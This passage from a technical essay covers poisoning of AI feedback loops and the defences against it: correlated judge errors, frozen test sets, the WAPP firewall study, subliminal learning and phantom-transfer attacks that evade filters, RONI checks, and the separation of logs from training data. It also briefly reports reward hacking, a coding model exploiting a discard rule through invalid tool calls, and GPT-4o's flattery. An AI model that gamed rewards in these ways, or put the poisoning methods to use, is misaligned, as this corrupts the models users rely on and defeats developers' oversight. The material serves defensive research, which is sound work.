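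Shared errors greatly reduce the value of a vote among models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The nine models were equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have produced fewer than one such case. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, a lower rate than unanimous independent judges would achieve. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar failure, in which a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model scored 90.5%.

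Stronger models may share more of their remaining errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models that judge which of two responses is better, as developers have models do to produce training data. Ten judges built from small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. On a second dataset, where they were much less accurate, the correlation was 0.60. Using these three to check one another would add little, although each is a better judge than the small models.

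A low average correlation between judges can also mislead. In one of Hossain's experiments, the researchers corrupted the data so that a group of judges with a common bias was wrong together. As the corrupted share rose to 20%, the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the judges appeared more independent, but the accuracy of decisions supported by a large majority fell to 79%.

### Shared data and other causes

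None of these correlations shows that shared training data is the cause. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested models on rough numerical estimates, lists other possible causes, such as the nature of the questions and errors in the answer key. Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models from the same company, or with the same architecture or a similar size, but accurate models made similar errors even when they differed in all three.

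Hard questions explain only part of why models make the same errors. In Kohli's main test, difficulty accounted for 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. But he measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, so shared errors on questions that are easy for people and hard for every model would count as unexplained. Hossain and colleagues instead measured difficulty by the errors of weaker models, and accounting for it hardly changed the correlation between the stronger models' errors. They do not claim to know what causes the correlation.

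Controlled comparisons give better evidence and point to more than one cause. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that automated decision systems that shared training data were reliably more likely to fail the same people. This finding supports the worry about shared logs most directly, though the systems were not chatbots learning from feedback.

Models can also share faults because they started from the same base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trained reward models from different base models on the same preference data, and each kept biases from its base. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), reward models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same outputs. A company that builds its assistant, reward model and monitor from one base model may therefore give them shared faults, even if it trains each on a separate log.

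All these studies compare models at a single point in time. None follows a company's model and its checks as both are trained on the same production log over successive releases, so the size of correlated drift in practice is unknown.

### Fixed points of comparison

To tell whether a model and the checks on it have drifted together, a developer needs a fixed reference, such as a *frozen test set* of cases chosen in advance, collected outside the production loop and never used for training. If the live monitors show steady quality while the score on the frozen set falls, the monitors have probably drifted along with the model. For judges, Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend estimating accuracy and shared mistakes on a small set of trusted examples, about 100 in their experiments.

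A test set of 100 cases can reveal only large changes. If a model gets 90% of them right, the standard error is 3 percentage points; with 10,000 cases it is 0.3. The set also has to test the behaviour that changed. OpenAI notes that the model's mentions of goblins did not cause a sharp fall in a test score, as other bugs do. Counting creature words in answers to a fixed list of prompts would have shown the trend, but someone would have had to think of doing so.

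Keeping an older judge model fixed helps developers tell whether scores rose because the assistant improved or because the judge became more lenient. Suppose last year's judge gave last year's assistant an average score of 70, and today's judge gives today's assistant 80 on the same prompts. If the old judge gives the new assistant 72, then by its scoring the assistant improved by only two points, and the other eight come from the change of judge. The new judge isn't necessarily wrong, since it may detect improvements that the old one missed, so people should read a sample of the answers on which the two judges differ most.

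The reference model must be old enough for gradual changes to show. If a bad habit becomes 5% more common with each release, a comparison with the previous version shows very little, but after ten releases the habit is 63% more common. An old reference can also have faults of its own, and the comparison will miss any that the new model shares.

A developer can also use a reference during training. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the model close to a fixed reference persona. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, this cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. The penalty would presumably help less if the reference already had the fault.

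### Training twins with and without a batch

Frozen tests and old references can show that a model has changed, but not which records changed it. To check whether a new batch of production data is responsible, the developer can train two copies of the model from the same weights with the same settings, one with the new batch and the other with an equal amount of older, checked data in its place. Without the replacement data, the second copy would train on less, which could also make the two copies differ. The developer then compares them on the frozen test set.

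Wei and Zhang's experiments similarly compare a model retrained on honest choices with one retrained on attacked choices. After just one round, the average reward on their scale from 1 to 10 was 6.36 with honest choices and between 5.47 and 5.65 under five versions of the attack. Such a comparison could have shown how much users' ratings contributed to GPT-4o's flattery.

One pair of twins may differ by chance. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges that differed only in the random seed, which sets the random choices made during training, and the judges' errors correlated at only 0.36 to 0.39. A developer should therefore train several pairs and look for a difference that recurs. Training several pairs of a large model takes a lot of compute, and a company that releases a new version every few hours would struggle to do it for each release. It could test small models or a weekly sample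 of batches instead, but might miss a fault that appears only in the full model.

Two copies of a model also share any faults it had before they were split. If OpenAI had split GPT-5.5 after it learned the goblin habit, both copies would have mentioned goblins.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of records

Developers can also compare the records themselves. A simple measure is the *total variation distance*. The developer sorts the old and new records into the same categories, takes the difference between the two shares in each category, ignores the signs and halves the sum:

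$$\text{TV}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |P(i)-Q(i)|.$$

Here $P(i)$ and $Q(i)$ are the shares of old and new records in category $i$. The distance is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no category in common. Suppose an assistant's work was 40% coding, 35% writing and 25% advice last month, and is 45%, 32% and 23% this month. The distance is half of $0.05+0.03+0.02$, or 0.05, so 5% of the records would have to change category to turn one mix into the other.

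The shift towards coding is probably harmless, but a rare fault can produce a much smaller distance. If the share of responses that mention goblins rises by 175%, from 0.04% (an invented starting share) to 0.11%, the distance between the old and new responses, sorted by whether they mention goblins, is 0.0007. An alarm set at 0.01 would go off for the shift towards coding but not for the increase in goblin mentions. Measuring each personality separately would have helped in OpenAI's case, because the goblin mentions were heavily concentrated in one of them.

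The distance can be zero even when attackers have changed which topics get which ratings. Suppose half the records concern one bank and half another, and each bank gets equal numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Attackers then shift all the thumbs-up to one bank and all the thumbs-down to the other. The overall mix of topics and the overall mix of ratings stay the same, so both distances are 0. A developer would detect the attack only by comparing topic and rating together, which gives a distance of 0.5. But combining many properties soon creates thousands of nearly empty categories, where chance alone produces large distances.

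### How a frozen test set goes stale

A test set that never changes gradually stops representing how people use the model, and its answers may become outdated, for example when software changes. The score can then stay high while the model fails at newer tasks, or fall because the model has learned the new correct answers.

Test cases can also leak into the training data. If an employee pastes a test question into the live product, the production logs will contain it, and the next round of retraining may include that record. The developer should search the retraining data for test cases, although a search for exact copies will miss paraphrases.

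Even a test set that never leaks becomes less useful each time a developer uses it to choose between versions. Suppose a team tests 20 equally good versions, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best score will on average be about 1.9 points too high. If the team keeps using the same cases to choose, it will favour versions that happen to do well on those cases. The team can reserve a second frozen set for occasional checks and not use it to choose between versions.

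Replacing an old test set all at once would break the comparison with earlier versions. The developer can instead collect a new set each year, again outside the production loop, and run several old and new models on both sets before retiring the old one. If the developer takes the new cases from the production log because that is quicker, the test set will begin to drift with the models it is meant to check.

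## Checking feedback before it is used for training

A developer can test new records before training on them, starting with the tests that need the least computation. They check whether a record is genuine and well formed, who sent it, whether independent sources agree with it over time, whether its content is unusual, and finally whether training on it makes a model measurably worse. Confirming that a record is genuine takes a server a fraction of a second, while measuring its effect requires training at least two models. Any of these tests can let poisoned records through or reject honest ones, often those from people who differ from the majority.

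### Two bad records in a thousand

The fullest test of several such checks together comes from web security. *WAPP* (2026), from the company Cyshield in Cairo and Coventry University's Egypt branch, concerns web application firewalls, which inspect requests before they reach a website. Its system learns from live traffic what legitimate input to each form field looks like, including its type and the characters people use. The firewall then blocks everything else. An attacker who gets malicious requests into the traffic during learning can make the firewall accept similar requests later.

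The researchers first switched the checks off and trained on 990 legitimate records plus a few malicious ones. For the login name on a deliberately insecure practice website, training on clean data produced a rule that blocked all ten test attacks. When 0.2% of the traffic was poisoned (about two records), the rule let through 17% of the attacks on average, which the researchers class as degraded. At 0.5% (about five records), it let through half, which they class as broken. At 1% and above, it let through all ten.

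The rule still accepted all 15 legitimate login names in the test set, so an operator who watched only for false alarms would have noticed nothing. So few records were enough presumably because a rule with no minimum frequency permits a character that appears only once or twice. Adding legitimate records to the data does not correct such a rule, because login names without a semicolon do not stop it from permitting one.

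### Genuine records

A server can confirm that feedback refers to an answer it gave. When it sends the answer, it attaches a code computed from the prompt, the answer and a secret key. The user's software returns this code with the rating, and the server recomputes it. If someone has changed the text, the codes differ. The server can also refuse a second rating of the same answer.

This stops a tampered program from inventing answers or submitting one rating a thousand times. It does not stop false ratings of real answers, which were all that the attackers in Hillel's experiments needed. Honest users lose little, though those with outdated software or poor connections will have more of their records rejected.

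The firewall study uses two rougher checks. WAPP drops requests that the firewall's existing rules flagged as attacks, and ignores a source after three flags. It also learns only from requests that the website answered successfully. Poisoned requests that get past the existing rules pass both checks.

### Who sent the record

Checks on senders mainly stop an attacker with few accounts or addresses. WAPP makes no rule for a page until it has at least 50 observations from at least 50 internet addresses. An optional cap, 30 by default, limits how many requests it learns from per address. Attackers can get around such limits by renting more addresses, and the researchers simulated one who used 60.

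The same limits can exclude small groups of honest users. Everyone in an office or a university may share one IP address and count as a single source. A page with only 40 regular users never gets a rule. In a chatbot service, a minimum of 50 accounts per topic would exclude most feedback on rare diseases or languages with few speakers. A developer might lower the minimum for those topics, but they also have the smallest amount of honest feedback to counter an attacker's.

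Developers can also trust some accounts more than others, for example by giving more weight to users whose past ratings matched those of trained annotators. This makes new accounts less useful to an attacker, though an attacker can rate honestly for a month and then start lying. Weighting ratings this way also favours users who share the annotators' tastes.

### Agreement over time

An attacker who must persuade many sources over a long period needs more resources and is easier to notice. WAPP ignores bursts of activity that last less than 12 hours. Its frequency rule permits a special character in a field only if the character appears in at least 90% of the values seen there. An attacker must therefore supply at least 90% of the records to make WAPP accept a character that honest users never type.

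Agreement is good evidence only when the sources are independent. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) studies a program that predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach, partly from public blacklists of misbehaving addresses. In one simulated attack, the attacker breaks into a few organisations and stages misbehaviour from them, which changes their reputation on all the blacklists. Comparing the lists would not reveal the attack, because the same misbehaviour would appear on all of them. Honest sources can also share a mistake, as the airline customers did when they praised a cancellation that never went through.

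A rule that discards minority views also discards corrections from people who are right before everyone else. If a law changes on Monday and three lawyers correct a chatbot's answer on Tuesday, the other users' ratings will still be based on the old law, and the rule will discard the lawyers' corrections until enough people have caught up. The developer can send such disagreements to an expert instead of deleting them, but experts can read only a small share of the records.

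### What seven signals achieved

To compare the signals, the researchers built a second dataset with 1,080 legitimate and 116 poisoned records. They trained on it with different signals switched on and gave each result a resilience score,

$$R=1-\frac{2EC}{E+C}.$$

Here $E$ is the share of test attacks that get through, and $C$ is the share of learned rules that let through at least one attack. The fraction is the harmonic mean of $E$ and $C$, and the score is 1 if no attack gets through.

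| Signals in use | Resilience |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Cap on requests per address | 53% |
| At least 50 addresses | 57% |
| At least 50 observations | 57% |
| Activity over at least 12 hours | 57% |
| No earlier attack flags | 73% |
| Successful response from the website | 73% |
| Character in at least 90% of values | 74% |
| All seven | 90% |
| An older method, by Kruegel and Vigna | 62% |

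The score differs from the share of attacks blocked. The learned rules stopped 43 of the 66 test attacks without any signals and 60 with all seven. The cap per address added nothing in any combination at the level of poisoning tested, and WAPP leaves it off by default. Removing the frequency rule from the full set lowered the score to 77%, while removing any other single signal did not lower it.

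The frequency rule also stopped the attacker who met the requirements on both sources and time by sending poison from 60 addresses for more than 12 hours. In 20 variants of this attack, the unwanted character never appeared in more than half of the values. The researchers do not claim that the system resists every attacker who adapts to it.

### The cost to legitimate users

When the researchers repeated the first experiment with the default checks switched on, no attack got through, even with 10% poisoned traffic. But the firewall now blocked 12 of the 15 legitimate login names (80%) and every legitimate comment in a free-text field. Both rules were unusable by the researchers' own limit of 5% false alarms.

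The frequency rule caused this. In the comments, 73% of legitimate values contained a full stop, 47% a comma and 20% an exclamation mark, all below the required 90%. The firewall rejected "Great product, arrived on time!" because of its punctuation. In the comparison of signals, the full set of signals blocked only 2% of legitimate requests, but those requests contained no free text with much punctuation.

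The system scores each rule by how many sources and observations support it. The login rule scored well, but it blocked 28 of the 43 legitimate login names in a more varied set. A developer who counts agreeing records can likewise become confident in a lesson that is wrong for many users.

Lowering the required frequency to 10% allowed all 43 names and still blocked 13 real attacks. But an attacker would then need to supply only 10% of the records, instead of 90%, to get a new character accepted. The attacker with 60 addresses, whose character reached 50% in the strongest variant, would presumably have succeeded.

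All these figures come from generated traffic on three test applications, with as few as 15 legitimate values in some tests. They show that a small amount of poison can ruin a simple learned rule and that a good defence can make the rule useless, but they provide little evidence of how often either would happen on a busy website. The 0.2% threshold does not carry over to chatbots, because a language model learns more gradually than a rule that either permits or forbids a character.

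### Unusual content

An anomaly filter removes records that are unlike the rest. It works against crude poison, such as emails containing an entire dictionary. But *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) notes that outlier detection can also select harmless outliers. In user feedback, these might include a question in Welsh, a rare programming language or a complaint about a fault nobody else has noticed.

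The developer also has to decide how much data to remove. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, whose stealthy attacks evaded leading defences for models that predict quantities, point out that most of those defences require the developer to know what share of the data is poisoned. A wrong estimate can harm the model even when there is no attack. If 2% of the records are poisoned and a filter removes the most unusual 10%, at least four fifths of the records it removes are unpoisoned. Their method, BayesClean, avoids the estimate by judging each record against the uncertainty of the model's prediction. It did better than earlier defences when the attacks were stealthy and many records were poisoned.

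Some poisoned records have nothing wrong with them individually. Suciu and colleagues attacked an Android malware detector by giving harmless apps some features of a malicious app they wanted it to miss, such as the permissions that app requests. A detector trained on enough of these apps learns to treat the features as harmless. The researchers submitted thousands of the altered apps to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus programs. Of 11,847 apps whose originals VirusTotal had labeled harmless, 10,536 (89%) kept that label after the change, and the label was correct because the altered apps were still harmless.

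Looking at the dataset as a whole may not help against such attacks either. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that an attack aimed at specific cases leaves no trace in the overall distribution of the data. They recommend identifying in advance which cases would be easiest to poison and protecting those. Their method ranks the cases using only a clean model, so the developer does not need examples of the attack.

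### Traits in data that never mention them

Harmful text is even harder for a content filter to catch when the harm is not in the text's meaning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) re-examines an effect reported in *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025). A *teacher* model is instructed to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tune a *student* model on the rest without showing it the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may now say cats, although no training record mentioned an animal.

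The effect almost disappeared when Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen student on data from GPT-4o, which suggests that teacher and student have to start from the same base model. Nief and colleagues found that it also vanished when they adjusted all the student's weights, but appeared when they used LoRA, which saves computation by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small addition to them. The effect also depended on the size of this addition, called its rank. A preference for cats passed on best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while the effect was weak or absent at very low or very high ranks.

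The effect also usually appeared only when the student had the same system prompt in training and testing. In one experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers naming wolves was 9% before training. At rank 32, it rose to 50% with the training prompt, but only to 13% when the researchers left the prompt out. Llama 3.1 did not show the effect.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile product of the training method, which seems right for the small open models they tested. But Cloud's team found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not publish the service's training method. In a feedback loop, successive versions of a model often share a base model and a system prompt, so two of the conditions for the effect may hold without any effort by an attacker.

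*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with ordinary text and between unrelated models. The teacher model was given a hidden instruction to favour a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and was asked to keep its answers short. It then answered 52,000 general prompts from Alpaca, a public training set. The researchers removed answers that matched any of about 100 patterns linked to the target. Another language model, which had been told about the attack, rated each remaining answer three times, and the researchers discarded any answer in which it found a trace of favour even once. One answer that passed both checks explained an API as "A software intermediary."

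Student models trained on the remaining data still acquired the preference. With Google's Gemma-3 as the teacher, GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80% of answers to questions about its favourites, even after the researchers had removed a random tenth of the data. The attack also worked, with varying strength, on Llama, Qwen and OLMo models. Models trained on clean versions of the data rarely named the target.

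The researchers then tried to clean the poisoned datasets with further filters. None of the main filters flagged more than 6% of the poisoned records, even when its designers gave it the target and method of the attack. Basic versions of the same filters flagged 4% to 8% of clean records, so a flag is little evidence that a record is poisoned. The filters do work against some attacks, since they caught every record of a conventional backdoor attack with a visible trigger.

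Having another model paraphrase every answer worked better than filtering. Reagan's share fell from 80% to 60% on GPT-4.1 and from 78% to 24% on the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini. Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions as marginal, which fits the first result but not the second. Paraphrasing did not help at all for the United Kingdom on GPT-4.1 Mini, so a developer could not rely on it.

This attack also worked only under certain conditions. In most of the experiments the teacher wrote every answer in the training set, so a filter that removed 6% of the records still left only poisoned ones. Success depended on the share of poisoned records rather than their number, the opposite of what Souly and colleagues had found for backdoors. Training on 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 worked as well as training on 4,000 among 10,000. Open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, passed on the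 preference much better than narrow ones. The researchers tested only supervised fine-tuning on short answers and did not check whether human readers would notice anything.

A chatbot user could not carry out this attack with ratings alone, because the model writes the answers. The results matter more to a developer who fine-tunes a new model on an old model's logged answers, because deleting the answers that express a slant in the old model may not keep that slant out of the new one. Draganov and colleagues suspect that models trained on similar text learn the same associations between wording and subjects. That would explain why the preference passes from one model family to another, but they have not identified the wording responsible.

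Testing the trained model caught some of what the filters missed. When the researchers asked the pro-Reagan models directly about their preferences, a judge found something odd in every evaluation, but in only 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The same questions were much less effective on models that showed the preference only after a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne treat data filters and records of where data came from as one of four layers of defence. The other three are secure infrastructure, examination of the finished model and monitoring in use.

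### Training with and without a batch

The most direct check is to train on the new records and measure the damage. Nelson and colleagues, who attacked the SpamBayes filter, proposed this as *Reject On Negative Impact*, or RONI. It turns a comparison of twin models into a rule for accepting data. The developer trains one model on trusted data $T$ and another on the same data plus a candidate batch $B$. The developer then compares their accuracy on separate trusted data $V$, repeating the comparison $k$ times with different samples:

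$$\Delta(B)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[\text{Acc}_{V_i}(T_i\cup B)-\text{Acc}_{V_i}(T_i)\Big].$$

If $\Delta(B)$ falls below $-\tau$, where $\tau$ is the largest loss the developer will tolerate, the developer rejects the batch.

In Nelson's experiment, each batch was a single email. The researchers drew 20 emails for training and 50 for validation, about half of them legitimate, and repeated this five times. Averaged over these draws, adding any dictionary email made the filter misclassify at least 6.8 more of the roughly 25 legitimate validation emails, compared with at most 4.4 more for any ordinary spam email. A threshold between these two numbers therefore separated the two kinds of email perfectly. However, the test included only 120 ordinary spam emails, and a larger sample might well contain one that crossed the threshold.

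The training sets had to be this small for a single record to matter, as Suciu and colleagues also found. One email among 10,000 would hardly change the filter. RONI therefore measures a record's effect on a tiny model, which may differ from its effect on the model the developer releases. Checking 100,000 emails one at a time with five repetitions also means training half a million extra filters. That is feasible for filters that count words but not for language models, so developers of large models would have to test whole batches.

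### Why the average hides a targeted change

Like any check on average accuracy, RONI can miss a targeted attack. Suppose a share $q$ of the trusted test cases concerns the attacker's subject, and poisoning lowers accuracy on those cases by $d$. If nothing else changes, then

$$\Delta(B)=-qd.$$

If one case in a thousand concerns a certain supplier and the model now gets all of them wrong, average accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points. A developer who tolerates a loss of 0.5 points will accept the batch. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 points would catch the attack but also reject many harmless batches, because accuracy varies by more than that between training runs. When the trusted data contain no such case, $q$ is zero and no threshold can catch the attack. This is why Nelson's focused emails passed the test. General-knowledge scores likewise barely changed in Hillel's attacks.

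Measuring accuracy on the target itself would be an improvement, but the developer would have to know which cases the attacker wants to change, as *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) points out. Suciu and colleagues tested a version of this check that adds each record to several small training sets and rejects the record if too many of the resulting models misclassify the target.

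A developer can instead guess, and keep separate tests for likely targets such as elections, medicines and certificate checks in code. More tests produce more false alarms. If each of 200 independent tests wrongly rejects a clean batch 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1-0.99^{200}\approx0.87.$$

A higher alarm threshold for each test reduces false alarms but lets smaller attacks through. The developer can repeat any test that raises an alarm, which requires more training but rules out most alarms caused by chance.

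Attackers can also spread the damage across many records. Suciu and colleagues warn that poisoned records may get past both versions of RONI if each has a small effect and they cause an error only in combination. Testing whole batches helps if the records arrive together, but an attacker can spread them across batches. If ten batches each lower accuracy by 0.4 points and the limit per batch is 0.5, all ten pass, and the model ends up 4 points less accurate. Comparing the model with an old reference model would reveal the loss.

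These checks all rely on the trusted data being sound. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) warns that defences of this kind are particularly vulnerable to an attacker who compromises the trusted set, for instance with correctly labelled records that look normal to a human reviewer. Old trusted data also put honest feedback on new topics at a disadvantage. A batch about a new programming language may slightly lower the score on older tasks while producing no gain the test can measure, so RONI would reject it.

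### When unclear feedback teaches nothing

These checks give no clear answer for many records. The developer can then abstain, so that the record neither rewards nor penalises the model. WAPP, for example, makes no rule for a page with fewer than 50 sources. Kongsilp's third judge abstained when a shopper's reaction was not a clear verdict, which kept out nearly all the misleading thanks.

Abstaining is safer than guessing, but it still changes what the model learns, because some people's feedback is clear more often than others'. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's feedback is in Welsh and the rest in English. A judge finds a clear verdict in 60% of the English reactions and 15% of the Welsh ones. In the data that remain, the Welsh share is

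$$\frac{0.10\times0.15}{0.10\times0.15+0.90\times0.60}\approx2.7\%.$$

Welsh speakers have lost almost three quarters of their influence on the next model, even though the judge has not misread any feedback. Satisfied users, who often move on without comment, and users who complain politely can lose influence in the same way.

The developer can correct the balance by giving each remaining Welsh record four times the weight. But a false rating in Welsh then also counts four times as much, which makes Welsh a more attractive target for an attacker. Weighting also cannot restore a group if the judge discards all of its feedback as unintelligible. A better judge for Welsh would avoid both problems, but it would take work to build and test.

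Attackers can exploit a rule that discards uncertain feedback even if none of their false records are accepted. If a developer trains on a correction only when 90% of the ratings support it, an attacker with just over 10% of the ratings can block a correction that every honest user supports. Models can exploit such a rule too, as Composer did when it learned to make invalid tool calls that Cursor discarded.

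A developer can find such effects by counting how many records each rule discards by language, task and type of user, and by having people label a random sample of the discarded records. If the discarded records contain many more complaints than the accepted ones, the rule is keeping evidence of failures out of the next model's training data.

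## Keeping production logs apart from retraining data

No check on feedback catches all poisoned records, so a developer also has to decide what to do with the records that pass every check. The simplest design sends them straight into training. The alternative is to keep production logs and retraining data in separate stores, controlled by different people and programs, and to have someone decide which records move from the logs to the retraining data.

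### The argument for separation

A service logs whatever its users send, and anyone can become a user, so strangers write much of the log. A false rating stored in a database does little harm unless an AI tool acts on the logs directly, as in the AIOps attacks. But if the rating is used for retraining, it has a lasting influence on everyone who uses the next version of the model.

No check between the logs and training reliably catches poisoned records. The main filters that Draganov and colleagues tried missed nearly all of them. AI 100-2, a catalogue of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025), notes that cleaning the data works better when an attacker controls a large share of it, and less well against stealthy attacks. *Machine learning principles*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises developers to use untrusted data only as a last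 resort, because methods for finding poison have mostly been tested in academia. A record should therefore enter training only if someone chooses it, not merely because a system logged it.

Past attacks fit this argument. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, learned from users' messages in real time, and Microsoft took it down after less than a day. Attackers also sent VirusTotal many similar samples from one family of ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files) to make the service misclassify that family. NIST points out that in these cases, as with Gmail's spam filter, the attackers created the poisoned data after the first release and relied on the developer to keep updating the model.

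Poisoning production logs can give an attacker faster feedback than poisoning web pages, so the accepted practice of training on strangers' web pages does not by itself justify retraining on logs automatically. Someone who poisons a web page may wait a year to learn whether it worked. When logs feed directly into retraining, the attacker can submit records, test the next version and adjust. A release every five hours, as at Cursor, allows more than thirty attempts a week. NIST also considers poisoning difficult in the real world because it requires some control over training, but automatic reuse of logs gives every user a little of that control.

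The second reason for separation is more practical. A single store cannot serve both investigation and retraining well, because investigators need a log that still contains the attacker's records, while retraining data should leave them out.

If checks miss some poison, the data chosen for retraining will still contain some. Only developers who never train on logs avoid this risk entirely. Others can use separation to make poisoning slower and more expensive, and to record who admitted which data.

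### From the log to a release

Hillel and colleagues used false ratings to make a model write insecure code that skips the certificate check. In a fully separated pipeline, a thumbs-up for such code has to pass eight boundaries before it can affect other users. No official text prescribes the whole sequence, but most of the boundaries appear in one text or another.

The service first writes the rating to a log store that training jobs have no permission to read. This prevents accidents as well as attacks, since a training job that an engineer points at the wrong folder fails with an error instead of poisoning the model. The restriction also has to cover copies, because companies often copy logs into other databases for their analysts, and a training job could read them there. The restriction does not stop an employee who has permission to export logs from passing them on.

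A copy of the rating then enters quarantine for, say, two weeks, because evidence of an attack often arrives late. If the company discovers a group of fake accounts on Thursday, it can still withdraw what they submitted on Monday. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from three other countries, applies the same idea to Wikipedia. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its text at known times, so an attacker can insert false edits just before a snapshot, and other editors may not correct them until afterwards. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. They recommend taking the pages in random order or freezing edits until reviewers have seen them, so that an attacker has to go undetected for longer. Quarantine does not help with a record that still looks innocent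 after two weeks, such as the certificate rating.

During the wait, the developer runs checks on senders, content and effect. These remove forged and crude records, but the certificate rating would pass most of them because a real account gave it to a real answer. If the developer uses a language model as a judge, an attacker can put instructions to the judge in the text it reviews, so the judge should be able to flag a record but not admit it to the retraining data.

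The developer next draws a random sample, perhaps 1% of the records that remain. An attacker then has to submit far more ratings to get the same number into training, but the proportion of false ratings stays about the same. Sampling therefore protects against attacks that depend on the number of poisoned records, like the backdoors of Souly and colleagues, but not against attacks that depend on the proportion of poisoned records, like those on Kloft and Laskov's anomaly detector.

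Promoting the sample to the retraining data should require a separate account that belongs neither to the team that runs the service nor to the program that trains the model. An intruder with one stolen password then cannot both plant records and approve them. The NCSC similarly recommends two-person controls where necessary, and splitting datasets so that no single labeller has access to a whole dataset.

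The weakness of promotion is that people can read very little of what they approve. If 100 of 100,000 records are poisoned and the reviewer reads 200 at random, the chance of seeing even one poisoned record is

$$1-0.999^{200}\approx0.18.$$

A reviewer would have to read about 3,000 records for a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one. They would also have to recognise it, which in the certificate example means noticing that working code lacks a safeguard.

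The approved records then become a fixed dataset version. The approving account calculates a *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and signs it with a private key. Before training starts, the training job recalculates the hash and stops if it does not match the signed one. The NSA recommends such signatures for all data used in training, including human feedback, and recommends that whoever revises the data sign the revision. If a database fails its check at the start of a training run, the agencies advise operators to abandon the run and audit the whole database. Signatures reveal tampering after approval and stop a job from using the wrong version by mistake, but they do not show that the data is true. If the reviewer approved the certificate rating, it has a valid signature even if it is wrong.

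Training runs in an isolated environment that can read the signed dataset and save a candidate model but has no connection to the live service. This prevents an intruder on the company's web server from reaching the training job, and prevents someone who takes over the training job from reading customers' conversations or releasing a model. Isolation does not change what the model learns from the dataset, so the false rating still has its full effect.

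The last boundary is a staged release, in which the candidate model goes to a small group of users before everyone else. The NCSC suggests running an updated model beside the old one in a closed test environment, or trying it on smaller groups if it needs real users. Amazon Web Services' *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* advises comparing the new model with earlier versions on the same test data and looking for declines in specific areas. If 1% of users get the new version for two days, a fault that shows up in that time affects only them. A staged release is much weaker against a backdoor that nobody triggers during those two days, or against a fault that users like, such as GPT-4o's flattery. Users probably wouldn't catch the missing certificate check either, though a specific test would.

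The certificate rating can therefore get through all eight boundaries, which protect better against intruders, mistakes and mass campaigns than against a single plausible lie.

### What a poisoned sample costs the attacker

Sampling is the one boundary whose effect is easy to calculate. Suppose an attacker needs $k$ poisoned records in the retraining data. If the developer samples a fraction $s$ of all ratings, and the checks remove a fraction $c$ of the poisoned ones, the attacker has to submit about

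$$N=\frac{k}{s(1-c)}$$

ratings. The example below uses $k=100$, a number that was enough in Hillel's experiment with false financial news but may be wrong for a commercial model.

With a 1% sample and checks that miss all the poison, the attacker needs 10,000 ratings to get an average of 100 into the sample. If each account can submit 20, that takes 500 accounts. Without sampling, 100 ratings from five accounts would be enough. Because the sample is random, 10,000 ratings give only about an even chance that it contains at least 100 of them. For a 95% chance, the attacker needs about 11,800 ratings, or 590 accounts. If the checks remove half the poison, all these numbers double.

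A determined attacker would not be stopped by needing 500 accounts, as Gmail's spammers showed, but 500 accounts that all rate answers on one subject are easier to notice than five. The limit on ratings per account also has to apply to the whole dataset. If each account can submit 20 ratings a month and the developer collects data for five months before retraining, the attacker needs only 100 accounts.

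Developers often have good reason not to sample ratings evenly. An even sample consists mostly of ratings on popular topics, so the model learns little about the others. A developer might instead take 1,000 ratings on every topic. To get 100 false ratings into a topic's 1,000, an attacker has to supply a tenth of all ratings on that topic, or one false rating for every nine honest ones.

| Honest ratings on the topic | Share of ratings sampled | False ratings needed | Accounts at 20 each |
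|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| 90,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 500 |
| 9,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 50 |
| 900 | 100% | 100 | 5 |

The quota is meant to help rare topics, but it makes the rarest topic in the table a thousand times easier to poison than the most popular one.

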